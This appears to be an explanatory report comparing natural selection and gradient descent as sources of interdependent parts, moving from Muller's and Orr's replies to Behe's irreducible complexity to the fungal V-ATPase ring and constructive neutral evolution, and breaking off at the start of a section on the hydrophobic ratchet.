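# How interlocking parts arise in evolution and in neural network training

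## How natural selection and gradient descent build in small steps

Natural selection and gradient descent both produce complicated working structures through many small changes. Natural selection acts on inherited variation over generations, and it accounts for eyes, wings and the protein machinery inside cells. Engineers use gradient descent to train artificial neural networks, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In both processes, each change depends only on conditions at that moment, not on what it might make possible later.

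Some mechanisms have several parts that work only in combination, so removing any one of them stops the whole. It is hard to see how small steps could have assembled such a mechanism if each part is useless alone, because the first parts would bring no benefit until the last one arrived. The biochemist Michael Behe named this property irreducible complexity. Proponents of intelligent design hold that a system with this property cannot have evolved from a simpler one, and their traditional example is the human eye, according to Scientific American's *Evolution of the Eye*. The article also notes that biologists can outline a series of simpler stages for the eye, using fossils, embryos and the eyes of living animals. Other systems have no such obvious series of stages.

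Trained networks also contain mechanisms of this kind. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which no engineer designed. It is a pair of components in different layers of a language model, and the second depends on the output of the first.

### Mutation, selection and drift

An organism's genome is a long DNA sequence, and a gene is a stretch of it that usually specifies a protein. A mutation changes the sequence by replacing one letter with another, or by deleting or duplicating a stretch. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help. If carriers of a mutation leave more offspring because of it, the mutation tends to become more common. This process is called natural selection. Biologists express the advantage as a selection coefficient *s*, where *s* = 0.01 means one percent more offspring on average.

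Some individuals leave more offspring than others by chance, so even a mutation with no effect on reproduction becomes rarer or more common from one generation to the next. Biologists call this genetic drift. Either selection or drift can bring a mutation to fixation, which means that every member of the population carries it.

In an idealised population of *N* individuals with two copies of each gene, a new neutral mutation starts as one copy among 2*N*, and its chance of eventual fixation is that share, 1/(2*N*). With 10,000 individuals, the chance is 1 in 20,000. A mutation with a one percent advantage (*s* = 0.01) has a chance of roughly 2*s*, or 2 percent, so about 98 of every 100 such mutations still vanish. Slightly harmful mutations can also fix, provided the harm is small compared with 1/(2*N*).

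A chance of one in 20,000 is small, but a large population also produces more mutations. If each gene copy mutates neutrally at a rate *μ* per generation, the population produces 2*Nμ* new neutral mutations, each with a 1/(2*N*) chance of spreading to the whole population, and the population size cancels out. Neutral changes therefore accumulate at the rate *μ* in large and small populations alike. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most evolutionary change at the molecular level is neutral, and *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning* (Galván, 2021) applies this idea to the design of neural networks. Neutral change matters for the puzzle of interlocking parts because it can spread through a whole species without ever having helped any organism.

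Gene duplication is a mutation that gives the genome a second copy of a gene. While one copy keeps doing the original job, the other can change with little harm to the organism. Often the changing copy decays into a non-working remnant. Sometimes it acquires a new function, or the two copies divide the original function between them.

A gene is essential if an organism without it dies or cannot reproduce. Researchers test this by deleting the gene. The result holds for one organism in one environment, and it can change even if the gene stays the same. For example, just after an essential gene has duplicated, deleting either copy does no harm because the other still performs its function. Once mutations disable one copy, the other is essential again.

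Mutations also alter each other's effects, which is called epistasis. The usual measure, which also appears in *Historical contingency and entrenchment in protein evolution under purifying selection* (2014), is the fitness effect of two mutations together minus the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two mutations each lower fitness by one percent alone but together raise it by three percent. The epistasis is then 3 − (−2) = 5 percentage points. This pair is a small example of the puzzle that opens this report, because whichever mutation comes first makes its carrier less fit. The route to the better combination therefore crosses a fitness valley, where the intermediates are less fit than both the start and the end.

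### Gradient descent in a transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures the model's error. For next-token prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and one half gives 0.69.

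Training starts from random weights. At each step a program computes the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and then moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights at step *t*, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the program computes the gradient from a random sample of the training data, because using all of it at every step would take too long. Most engineers use refinements of this rule that rescale the step for each weight.

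If the step is small enough, the loss on the sample falls by about η times the squared length of the gradient. The loss on other text may rise or fall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, derives an approximation in which the change in loss on a test example is −η times the dot product of that example's gradient and the training example's gradient. The test loss falls when the two gradients point in similar directions and rises when they oppose each other.

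A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a gradient of zero, so the rule above leaves it unchanged. Training therefore has a milder form of the puzzle of useless parts. If a component contributes nothing until a second component works, the gradient moves it little or not at all in a useful direction.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the stream holds the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers have added. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the stream at each position separately, and attention heads, which carry information from one position to another.

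An attention head computes three kinds of vectors, called queries, keys and values, by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The query at the current position encodes what information is relevant there, and the key at each available position encodes what information that position contains. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and rescales the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream at the current position.

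Heads in later layers take as input what earlier heads have added, which is how one part of a network comes to depend on another. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test whether a behaviour depends on a circuit, researchers use ablation. They switch off the circuit's components, for example by replacing their outputs with an average, and measure how much performance drops. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If accuracy drops from 80 to 20 percent, the score is 0.75.

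Ablation resembles deleting a gene and has a similar weakness, since a backup component can hide the importance of the missing one. Ablation also seldom gives clear results. A circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Earlier stages are easier to study in network training than in evolution. Engineers can save a complete copy of a network's weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training and run it later, whereas a fossil preserves only part of a dead organism.

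### The two processes side by side

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varies | DNA, between the members of a population | The weights of a single network |
| What is scored | Survival and reproduction of whole organisms | The loss on a sample of training data |
| What counts as a step | A mutation arises in one individual and spreads | One update, which can shift every weight at once |
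| Must every intermediate survive? | Yes, each ancestor had to live and reproduce | No, a network that predicts badly still gets its next update |

Researchers disagree about how deeply natural selection and gradient descent differ. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats SGD as cumulative selection on the weights. It considers the objection that the gradient biases variation, whereas mutation is random, and replies that breeders also steer variation, yet domestication still fits the general scheme. The contrast is sharper if evolution works as Iacovacci describes it in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026). There, each mutation is a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated case, and selection keeps changes that do no harm. Gradient descent runs no such trials. The program calculates the effect of a slight change in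 every weight and then changes all of them.

The Alignment Forum post *gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* describes a hypothetical network with interlocking parts. It has two identical modules and a combining function that ruins the output whenever the modules disagree. Random mutation will almost never change both modules in the same way, so nearly every mutant fails, whereas gradient descent changes both together.

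Gradient descent can lower the loss by changing two weights together, even when changing either one alone by the same amount would raise it. Suppose weights *a* and *b* start at 0 and the loss is (*a* + *b* − 2)² + 100(*a* − *b*)². The first term shrinks as the sum of the weights approaches 2, and the second grows with any mismatch between them. The starting loss is 4, and raising *a* alone by 0.1 increases it to 4.61. But the gradient is the same for both weights, so a gradient step raises them equally, and when both reach 0.1 the loss is 3.24.

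The size of the change is decisive, because raising *a* alone by just 0.01 *lowers* the loss, to about 3.97. With small enough mutations, the two methods behave more alike. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, proves a general result of this kind for an algorithm that makes several mutants of one parent and keeps the best of the family. In the limit of small mutations, the algorithm follows the gradient on average, with added random noise and a cap on step length.

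*Direct From Darwin* (2026) reviews several other formal links between the two processes, including a law from the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank that covers both: Δθ = *M f* + *b* + ξ. The change in any set of traits or weights, Δθ, is a force *f*, rescaled by *M*, plus a bias *b* and noise ξ. In plain gradient descent, the force is the downhill slope of the loss and *M* is the learning rate.

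These results hold only for small changes on smooth fitness landscapes. DNA mutations are discrete. A mutation can swap one amino acid for another or delete a gene, and there may be no smaller version of that change for selection to act on first. So the equivalence between natural selection and gradient descent is weakest for mutations that create or disable a part.

### Explaining a network by its history

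The comparison between the two processes has a second use, which depends less on the mathematics. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, described it in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article in The Gradient. She criticizes the habit of examining only the finished network and inferring a purpose for whatever turns up there. Biologists learned to distrust such inferences because a structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a function. It may also depend on an earlier development, as complex eyes could evolve only after light sensing.

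Saphra's best example comes from image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats. In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she explained that performance improved when researchers prevented these seemingly necessary neurons from developing, and suggested that the neurons might be vestigial. Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, state this more firmly in *Position* (2026) and credit later work with showing that the neurons are a remnant of early training.

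Ablation tests what a component does by switching it off, but the results can mislead. Saphra points out in Quanta Magazine that a neuron can interact strongly with the rest of the model, so switching it off does damage for reasons unrelated to its supposed job. Timing gives an independent check, because a structure responsible for an ability should arise together with it. In language models that learn by filling in hidden words, researchers found that attention patterns matching the grammar of a sentence appeared first and that grammatical ability rose soon after. Barez and colleagues report that when the researchers suppressed these patterns, the ability came later.

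That last experiment was an intervention. Saphra insists that interventions are necessary, because watching a sequence of checkpoints cannot by itself establish a cause. She also concedes that some claims require no history, and warns that SGD "is not literally biological evolution". This difference does little to weaken her argument, which requires only that a structure's origin can leave traces we would not predict from its present function. That can be true of a network whether or not anything like selection took place in it. But because of the difference, an explanation that works for proteins has to be tested separately on networks.

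Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, has mostly described what mechanisms those networks contain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists how and why these mechanisms form among the open research opportunities. The geneticist Hermann Muller argued early in the twentieth century that parts that start out optional can become necessary, but nobody appears to have compared his argument directly with the circuits of a neural network.

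Some existing work makes related comparisons. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on circuits, suggested in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that circuits might compete within a network as genes or species do, with the less useful circuit gradually losing its gradient. He called the piece a rough note and himself a lay person in biology. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, compares biochemical and neural circuits with artificial ones and leaves largely open how alike they are. *Evolution-Bootstrapped Simulation* (2024) says that known types of neural network have no irreducible complexity. But that claim is about whether networks could arise without human designers, and it is based on the simplicity of their repeated units. It does not address the circuits that form among those units during training.

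The biological and machine-learning studies relevant to interlocking parts were mostly written independently of each other, and any parallel between them is an inference from separate experiments.

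## Muller's account of how added parts become necessary

Hermann Muller described interlocking parts in 1918, in a long paper on the genetics of fruit flies. The paper dealt with a laboratory stock that had begun to breed true for Beaded, a trait that gives the wings notched edges. This was unexpected because a fly with one copy of the Beaded mutation had notched wings, but a fly with two copies died. When two flies with one copy each mate, a quarter of their offspring inherit two copies and die, half inherit one copy, and a quarter inherit none, so a third of the survivors should have normal wings.

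Muller traced this to a second lethal mutation, in a different gene on the partner chromosome. Every living fly in the stock had one chromosome with Beaded and one with the second lethal. Offspring with two copies of either chromosome died, and the surviving half had the same combination as their parents. Geneticists call such a pair balanced lethals.

The explanation was more plausible if lethal mutations were common, and Muller gave a reason to expect that. In a passage reproduced by the TalkOrigins Archive, a website that collects replies to creationist arguments, he compared the organism to a complicated machine that had grown up gradually and works only through the combined action of many parts. Many of those parts were merely useful at first and became necessary later, because other necessary parts changed in ways that relied on them. Losing or even slightly changing any one part is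 then likely to be fatal, so Muller expected very many mutations, and perhaps most, to be lethal. Geneticists of the time could recognise a mutation only by its effect on the animal, so his prediction did not cover the many changes in DNA that have no effect.

He returned to the idea in 1939, in a paper on whether evolution can run backwards. The palaeontologist Louis Dollo had proposed in 1893 that an organism never returns exactly to an earlier state, and Muller offered a genetic reason why true reversal should be rare. Once a new structure is established, further mutations persist only if they work with the genes already present. Some of those mutations happen to depend on the new structure. As they accumulate, removing the structure does more and more harm. This is entrenchment, in which a change becomes harder to reverse as later changes come to depend on it.

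Muller added that the new part may become established with or without selection, so his account does not require the part to have been useful at first. Biologists later developed this possibility as constructive neutral evolution.

### Behe's argument

Muller regarded interdependence as an ordinary result of evolution, but in his 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*, Michael Behe treated it as evidence that some systems did not evolve gradually. *Irreducible complexity*, a University of Utah reading guide for students, quotes an 1866 address in which Joseph John Murphy made the same basic argument about the eye, claiming that every part would be useless without all the rest. Behe applied the argument to molecules. He accepted that species share common ancestors and that natural selection operates, but denied that natural selection could have built certain molecular systems in small steps.

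Behe defined an irreducibly complex system as a single system of several well-matched, interacting parts that contribute to its basic function, where removing any one part makes the system effectively stop working. His standard illustration was a mousetrap, which needs its platform, spring, hammer, catch and holding bar. The philosopher Paul Draper (2002), in *Irreducible Complexity and Darwinian Gradualism*, sets out the argument that Behe built on this definition. It has four steps:

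1. If such a system evolved gradually, it did so directly or indirectly. On a direct route, the system keeps the same function and mechanism throughout and only gets better. On an indirect route, the function or the mechanism changes along the way.
2. A direct route is impossible, because any precursor that lacks a part is by definition nonfunctional.
3. An indirect route is possible, but it becomes much less likely as the system becomes more complex.
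4. So it is very unlikely that a highly complex system of this kind evolved gradually.

Behe inferred that an intelligent agent had designed these systems. Draper sets that inference aside because Behe does little to defend it, and concentrates on the case against gradual evolution. Draper points out that irreducibility excludes only the direct routes. The case against indirect routes rests on the large number of parts, so an example with few parts cannot refute it.

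Muller's account contradicts the second step. As the TalkOrigins Archive explains, that step assumes that direct evolution only adds parts, but evolution can also change or remove them. A precursor therefore need not be the final system minus a part. Removing a part from a modern system shows how the other parts perform in their present form, but their ancestors may have worked well without that part.

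Behe proposed a second definition in 2000, which applies to the evolutionary pathway rather than the finished system. Under this definition, a pathway is irreducibly complex if it contains one or more unselected steps, which are mutations that the outcome requires but that selection did not favour. The number of these steps is the pathway's degree of irreducible complexity. To count them, a researcher would have to know which mutations occurred, in what order, and how each affected the organism's fitness. Removing parts from the finished system does not provide this information.

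### How one part comes to need another

In *Darwin v. Intelligent Design (Again)*, a review of Behe's book for Boston Review, the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr answered Behe with Muller's idea. Orr described a part A that does some job, perhaps badly. A second part, B, is added and helps. Later A changes so that it no longer works without B. The invented numbers below measure how well the system does its job.

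| Stage | Performance | If A is removed | If B is removed | Necessary parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A works alone | 10 | 0 | (not yet present) | A |
| B improves A | 15 | 0 | 10 | A |
| A changes to A*, which needs B | 20 | 0 | 0 | A* and B |

Performance rises at every step, so selection could favour each one, and the result still meets Behe's 1996 definition. Removing B now leaves only A*, which does nothing alone. But the ancestor without B had A, which worked, so A* alone was never a stage in this history.

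The order of the changes matters. If A had changed to A* before B arrived, performance would have dropped from 10 to 0, a fitness valley that adding B first avoids. Separately, changing A to A* lowers performance by 10 and adding B raises it by 5, but together they raise it by 10. By the measure in the previous section, the epistasis is 10 − (−10 + 5) = 15. Each mutation in the earlier pair did harm without the other, so both orders crossed a valley. Muller's account explains how evolution can reach an interlocking system, but only if at least one order involves no loss.

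Reversal is difficult in the same example. Losing B first would stop the system completely, so the only gradual way back is for A* to revert to A and then for B to disappear. Each step is a loss of 5, so selection opposes both. If several other parts have also come to depend on B, all of them must revert before the organism can safely lose it.

This pathway has a degree of zero by Behe's second definition, because selection favoured every step. If A* had performed no better than A, the last step would have been neutral and the degree would have been one. Drift could still have spread the change through the population. A degree above zero therefore does not make a pathway impossible, though several unselected steps in a row could take a long time.

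Orr compared the process to writing software. A programmer adds a line to make a program more efficient, later changes rely on it, and eventually the program fails without it. The program worked at every stage, yet it may be impossible to tell from the final version what order the lines were written in. His first biological example was the lung. Breathing air was at first only an advantage that let some animals use dry land, but their descendants became so adapted to land that they could not live without lungs.

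Gene duplication gives a more precise example, and Orr called it a special case of Muller's theory. Myoglobin, which carries oxygen in muscle, and haemoglobin, which carries it in blood, descend from copies of one gene, and humans now need both. Haemoglobin also has interlocking parts. *Irreducible Complexity Demystified* (Dunkelberg, 2003) explains that the human molecule combines two alpha chains and two beta chains. When one chain binds oxygen, the whole molecule changes shape and the next chain binds more easily, so haemoglobin loads oxygen quickly in the lungs and unloads it in the tissues. This mechanism fails if either type of chain is missing. Lampreys and hagfish have only one type and transport oxygen less efficiently. Dunkelberg concludes that the duplication that produced the two types occurred in the ancestor of all living jawed vertebrates.

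In *The Sterility of Darwinism*, his 1997 reply to Orr, Behe objected that similar gene sequences may show common ancestry but do not show that natural selection built anything. That is correct, but Muller's account does not require sequence similarity to be evidence of selection. If one gene is a copy of another, the organism's ancestors lived without the copy before the duplication, so the copy was once dispensable, whatever caused the later changes.

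Behe's other objection was that no single part of a mousetrap catches mice even badly, so nothing can play the role of A. He developed this point in *Reply to My Critics* (2001). There he rejected the lung example because an organ contains many separate molecular systems, and because an animal's lungs go on working if it loses a leg. But he accepted that Orr's two-part scenario could happen among proteins. A protein might have a weak activity, a second protein might bind to it and stabilise its active shape, and further mutations might leave the first protein inactive on its own. Behe's 1996 definition would count the result as irreducibly complex, which he had not intended.

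He repaired the definition by adding one word, so that the system must be *necessarily* composed of several parts. This excludes any task that one component could perform by the same mechanism, but still includes systems such as the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that he thinks needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor.

The repair makes irreducible complexity harder to demonstrate, because biologists can no longer identify it by removing a system's parts one at a time. Systems produced by Muller's process also stop working when a part is removed, so biologists would have to show that no simpler version could ever have done the job. Behe also acknowledged that his definition concerned removing parts from a working system, whereas evolution has to bring the parts together in the first place, and he hoped to correct this later.

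Still, his objection identifies a real limit of Muller's process, which starts with something that already works. If a function needs at least three parts, the process can explain how a system of three grew into a system of forty, all of them now necessary, but not how the first working set of three arose.

### The stone bridge and the arch

A part can also become necessary because another part disappears. The TalkOrigins Archive illustrates this with a stone bridge. Three square stones fill a gap side by side, so people can walk across the top. A builder lays a long flat stone over all three, and the bridge still works, though it may be no better. The builder then removes the middle stone. The flat stone now spans the space between the outer two, and removing any of the three remaining stones ruins the bridge.

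The bridge was usable at every stage. Taking away the flat stone now would leave two stones with a hole between them, but the bridge never passed through that state, because the middle stone was there before the flat one was added. One weakness of the example is that the original row also needed all three of its stones, so the number of necessary parts did not grow. The bridge does illustrate how a new part can become necessary through the loss of an old one.

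The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith used an arch to make a similar point in his 1985 book *Seven Clues to the Origin of Life*. The stones of an arch hold each other up, so none will stay in place until all are there. Masons therefore build the arch over a temporary support and remove it afterwards. Cairns-Smith argued that the components of present-day biochemistry depend on each other in the same way, and that they must once have depended on something that has since disappeared.

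The bridge is a closer parallel to evolution than the arch. Masons put up centering, the temporary frame that supports an arch during construction, because they plan to build the arch. Natural selection cannot preserve a support because a future structure will need it, so a biological scaffold must have been useful in its own right or have spread by chance. The bridge's middle stone was useful from the start because people walked on it.

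### What would identify each route

These examples involve three different processes, and each leaves different evidence.

*Later dependence* is the process Muller described. A part joins a system that already works, and later changes make it necessary. To demonstrate this, biologists need an ancestor, or a living relative that resembles one, that does the same job without the part. Lampreys and hagfish provide this evidence for haemoglobin. Biologists also need to find the changes that made the other parts depend on the added one. A stronger test is to reconstruct the ancestral version of a part that now depends on the added part and show that it works alone.

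In *co-option*, an existing part takes on a new function. Darwin used this idea in 1859. According to the University of Utah guide, he observed that one organ can have several functions, at the same time or at different times, and that several organs can share one function. Evidence for co-option would show that the same part, or a clear relative of it, did something else before the new system existed.

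Fossils provide evidence of how the mammalian ear evolved. Three small bones carry sound from the eardrum to the inner ear, and Draper discusses the biologist Kenneth Miller's claim that hearing fails if any one of them is missing. One of the bones came from the reptilian ear, which worked by a different mechanism. The other two came from the rear of the reptilian lower jaw, and fossils show them shrinking and moving backwards over several million years.

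A much more recent case involves the wood preservative pentachlorophenol, which manufacturers introduced in the 1930s and which is not known to occur naturally. Dunkelberg describes a soil bacterium that needs three enzymes to digest it. The first replaces a chlorine atom, the second removes two more, and the third breaks open the ring of carbon atoms. The bacterium already used the first and third enzymes on milder natural compounds. The second had another job in the cell, and a recent mutation appears to have made the cell produce it constantly, so it was available when the new chemical arrived. Nobody observed the mutation, but the compound's short history makes a recent origin very likely.

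*Scaffolding* is a part that a system needs while it is being built but later loses. It is the hardest of the three to demonstrate because the part is no longer there. Biologists have to show that the ancestor had it and that the developing system relied on it.

The Venus flytrap is a good candidate for the process Muller described. Its trap has two lobes, a hinge, trigger hairs and spines along the edges. Its relatives the sundews catch insects with glue. In the sundew that Darwin studied, sticky tentacles at the edge of the leaf take from one hour to more than five to bend over a trapped insect, and the leaf often curls into a cup. Darwin suggested that the flytrap's ancestor had a similar leaf and that rapid movement made up for the loss of the glue. Genetic studies have since placed the flytrap in the sundew family and support the view that snapping traps evolved from sticky ones. If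 so, the glue would have held insects while the leaf was still too slow to catch them by movement alone. Once the leaf was fast enough, the plant could have lost the glue, and it would then have depended on the snap to catch prey.

The evidence for this route is thinner than for the other two. Dunkelberg notes that the flytrap has left almost no fossils beyond a few grains of pollen. The family tree supports the loss of the glue, but nobody has found an intermediate plant with both a snapping trap and glue. The idea that the glue kept the trap working in the meantime is an inference from how sundews feed today. The fossil record of the ear and the known functions of the bacterial enzymes give more direct support for co-option.

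It is also debatable whether the flytrap is irreducibly complex, because this depends on how one defines its parts and its function. Dunkelberg gives the example of a leg, which stops working if any one of its three large sections is missing but can lose several individual bones and still work.

A single system can involve more than one of these processes. Bones from the jaw were co-opted into the ear, and hearing later came to depend on them. Muller's process, by which added parts become necessary, starts from a set of parts that already works, and co-option can supply that first set.

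### Possible but improbable

Behe allowed for indirect routes from the start, writing in 1996 that one cannot definitely rule them out, but that their likelihood "drops precipitously" as a system becomes more complex. Dunkelberg objects that Behe offers no evidence for this decline. He adds that a more complex system has probably had a longer history, which gives its parts more opportunity to change function. Draper concludes that Behe's argument is incomplete because it rules out some routes and leaves others open.

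But Draper defends Behe against the popular rebuttal that cites the mammalian ear. The ear has only five components, counting the membranes at either end, so it does not refute Behe's claim about probability, which concerned systems with many more. The flagellum, for example, needs about forty genes. A convincing estimate would have to cover every route by which such a system could arise, including all the earlier uses its parts might have had, and Behe did not attempt one.

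Orr partly agreed with Behe. In his 1996 review, he dismissed the idea that mutation could produce all the parts at once as hopelessly unlikely. He also doubted that evolution often recruits a ready-made set of parts for a new function, which he compared to expecting half of a car's transmission to help with the airbags. He argued instead that parts which are only helpful when added can become necessary later. The bacterial enzymes suggest that he was too pessimistic about recruitment, at least for small systems whose parts come from related chemical tasks.

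By 2002 the dispute had moved from whether such systems can evolve to how particular ones did. Orr (2002), in *Book Review*, discussed *No Free Lunch* by William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who supports intelligent design. Dembski more or less conceded that later dependence and scaffolding could produce irreducibly complex systems. But he complained that nobody had worked out either process in detail for an actual biochemical system, and he considered the lack of detailed scaffolding models a reason for scepticism.

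Orr replied that this was a different argument. Behe had claimed that gradual evolution could not produce such systems, and Orr said this claim was wrong whether or not anyone knew which protein came first. He added that intelligent design offered no historical detail of its own. NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, quotes his later answer to the same complaint in *Orr on "intelligent design" in The New Yorker*. He wrote that what counts as a sufficiently detailed history is subjective, and that biologists know a great deal about how biochemical systems evolved.

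Orr had written that biologists might never reconstruct the history of a given pathway. Behe took him to mean that the pathway evolved gradually whatever the evidence, and thought this attitude protected evolutionary theory from any test. In 2001 he proposed an experiment in which researchers would put bacteria without a flagellum under pressure to move and see whether they evolved one within ten thousand generations. Success would refute him, but failure would mean much less, because bacteria in nature have had billions of years and far larger populations.

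Behe's criticism of an experiment that Miller had cited against him was stronger. The microbiologist Barry Hall had deleted the gene for an enzyme that lets the bacterium *E. coli* digest the sugar lactose, and the bacteria evolved a replacement. Behe pointed out that Hall had removed only one part, and that the replacement came from an enzyme that could already break down lactose slightly. Hall also had to add a chemical to make the cells produce the protein that brings lactose inside. The experiment shows that evolution can replace a missing part, which is easier than assembling a system from several parts that do not yet work together.

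Orr's argument refutes the claim that irreducibly complex systems cannot evolve directly, because one workable route is enough to disprove it. The argument does not show that any given system took that route, which biologists have to test by reconstructing the ancestral parts and finding out what they could do.

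## The fungal proton pump: a required part that brought no gain

*Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of this kind on the V-ATPase, a protein machine that makes compartments of the cell acidic by pumping protons into them. All eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, have it. The machine includes a ring of proteins in the membrane that rotates to move the protons across.

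In animals and most other eukaryotes, the ring contains one copy of Vma16 and several copies of Vma3. Fungi have a third protein, Vma11, which always sits in the same place, between Vma16 and a copy of Vma3. If a yeast cell lacks any one of the three, the pump fails. The fungal ring therefore passes Behe's test of removing one part at a time, even though animal cells do the same job with only two kinds.

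### Rebuilding the ancestral ring

Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene, which duplicated before the last common ancestor of all living fungi, about 800 million years ago. To infer the ancestral proteins, the researchers collected 139 sequences of the ring proteins from fungi, animals and single-celled organisms, and worked out the family tree that best explained the differences among them. A program then used the tree and a model of how readily amino acids replace one another to find the ancestral sequence that made the modern ones most probable.

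The researchers named the shared ancestor of Vma3 and Vma11 Anc.3-11. They also reconstructed an ancestral Vma16, as well as Anc.3 and Anc.11, the two descendants of Anc.3-11 in the common ancestor of fungi. They then put genes for these proteins into modern yeast. Yeast with a failed pump cannot grow on a medium rich in calcium chloride, so growth there is a sign that the ring works.

Anc.3-11 restored growth in yeast that lacked either Vma3 or Vma11, and partly restored it in yeast that lacked both, which neither modern protein can do. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. A ring of two kinds of protein can therefore support growth in a cell that now depends on three. Some positions in the inferred sequences were uncertain, so the researchers also tested alternative amino acids with a probability above 20 percent, and the proteins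 still worked.

Anc.3 and Anc.11 were more limited. Anc.3 could replace Vma3 but not Vma11, and Anc.11 could replace Vma11 but not Vma3.

### Two copies, two different losses

This is because Vma16's clockwise and anticlockwise neighbours bind to different surfaces on it. In modern yeast, Vma3 fits on the clockwise side and only Vma11 fits on the anticlockwise side.

Finnigan and colleagues tested which positions the ancestral proteins could fill by fusing each one to either side of Vma16 to fix its place in the ring. Anc.3-11 worked on both sides. Anc.3 worked only on the clockwise side, and Anc.11 only on the anticlockwise side. Each copy had lost an ability to bind that the other had kept, so a complete ring now needed both.

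The researchers then looked for the mutations responsible. Anc.3-11 differs from its descendant Anc.3 at 25 amino acids and from its other descendant, Anc.11, at 31. The team introduced 21 of these changes, which later fungi had conserved, into Anc.3-11 one at a time. Two stood out: V15F, which replaces the amino acid valine with phenylalanine at position 15, and M22I, which replaces methionine with isoleucine at position 22. The scores below are the researchers' rough grades of growth converted to numbers, from 0 for no growth to 6 for the growth of normal yeast.

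| Protein added | Growth of yeast without Vma3 | Growth of yeast without Vma11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anc.3-11 | 4 | 2 |
| Anc.3-11 with V15F | 0 | 4 |
| Anc.3-11 with M22I | 5 | 1 |
| Anc.11 | 0 | 6 |
| Anc.3 | 6 | 0 |

V15F occurred on the branch to Anc.11 and on its own abolished the ability to replace Vma3. M22I occurred on the branch to Anc.3 and removed most but not all of the ability to replace Vma11, so other mutations must have contributed to that loss.

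These results suggest the following history. Just after the duplication, the two copies were identical, and a ring could form from either or both. One copy then lost a binding surface, which did no harm because the other copy could still fill every position. Later the second copy lost a different surface, which was also harmless because the first copy could fill the one position that the second no longer fitted. From then on, losing either gene stopped the pump.

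### Constructive neutral evolution

The ring is an example of constructive neutral evolution, in which the number of required parts grows through changes that bring no advantage. According to Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, Covello and Gray sketched the idea in 1993 to explain a process called RNA editing. They drew on an earlier neutral model of how genetic codes change, by Osawa and Jukes. Arlin Stoltzfus generalised the idea and named it in 1999. The process has four stages:

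1. The system acquires spare capacity, such as a second copy of a gene or a protein that happens to bind to another.
2. A mutation damages a part that used to manage alone. The spare capacity makes up for the damage, so the mutation can spread by drift.
3. The system now depends on what was once spare, and selection removes any organism that loses it.
4. Further damage accumulates under the same protection, which makes a return to the simpler state less and less likely.

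"Neutral" here also covers the slightly harmful changes that can spread by drift.

The last stage works like a ratchet because there are more ways to damage a protein than to repair it. Suppose twenty equally likely mutations can each weaken a binding surface, and only an exact reversal repairs the damage. After the first mutation, further damage is nineteen times as likely as repair. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit, 2025) also describes the ratchet as a matter of probability, and extends the theory to animal behaviour.

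Reversal is therefore difficult because it requires one of a few specific mutations. With such a mutation, one copy in the ring could regain its lost surface without harm, and the cell could then lose the other copy. Selection does not oppose this route, whereas in Orr's example of parts A and B, each step back made the system perform worse.

RNA editing follows the same pattern without a duplicated gene. In trypanosomes and related single-celled organisms, many mitochondrial genes have missing or extra letters, and enzymes correct the RNA copies before the cell makes proteins from them. The errors would have been very harmful if they had appeared before the enzymes. Covello and Gray proposed that the enzymes were already present and had other uses, so errors they could correct built up without doing damage. The finished proteins are no better than those of organisms that do not edit. Muñoz-Gómez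 and colleagues acknowledge that the case for this history rests more on logic than on experiments.

Muller allowed that a new part could become established without selection, and this theory explains how such a part can then become necessary. In Orr's example, selection favoured part B because it improved A, but Vma11 did not have to improve anything. The second gene only had to persist until both copies had lost some function.

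Behe's second definition counts the unselected steps in a pathway. If selection favoured neither the duplication nor the two losses, this pathway has a degree of irreducible complexity of at least three. It was still gradual, because the pump worked after every step. The mutations did not have to coincide, and each could spread through the population before the next occurred.

The direction of evolution in the proton pump's ring comes largely from mutation, because mutations destroy binding more often than they create it. Stoltzfus (2012) points out in *Constructive neutral evolution* that, in classical neo-Darwinian thinking, only selection can build complex features or give evolution a direction.

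### The hydrophobic ratchet

Many proteins work in pairs or larger groups of identical copies. In 2020, Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and their colleagues showed that such a group can become necessary without bringing any benefit, although biologists usually explain these groups by their benefits.

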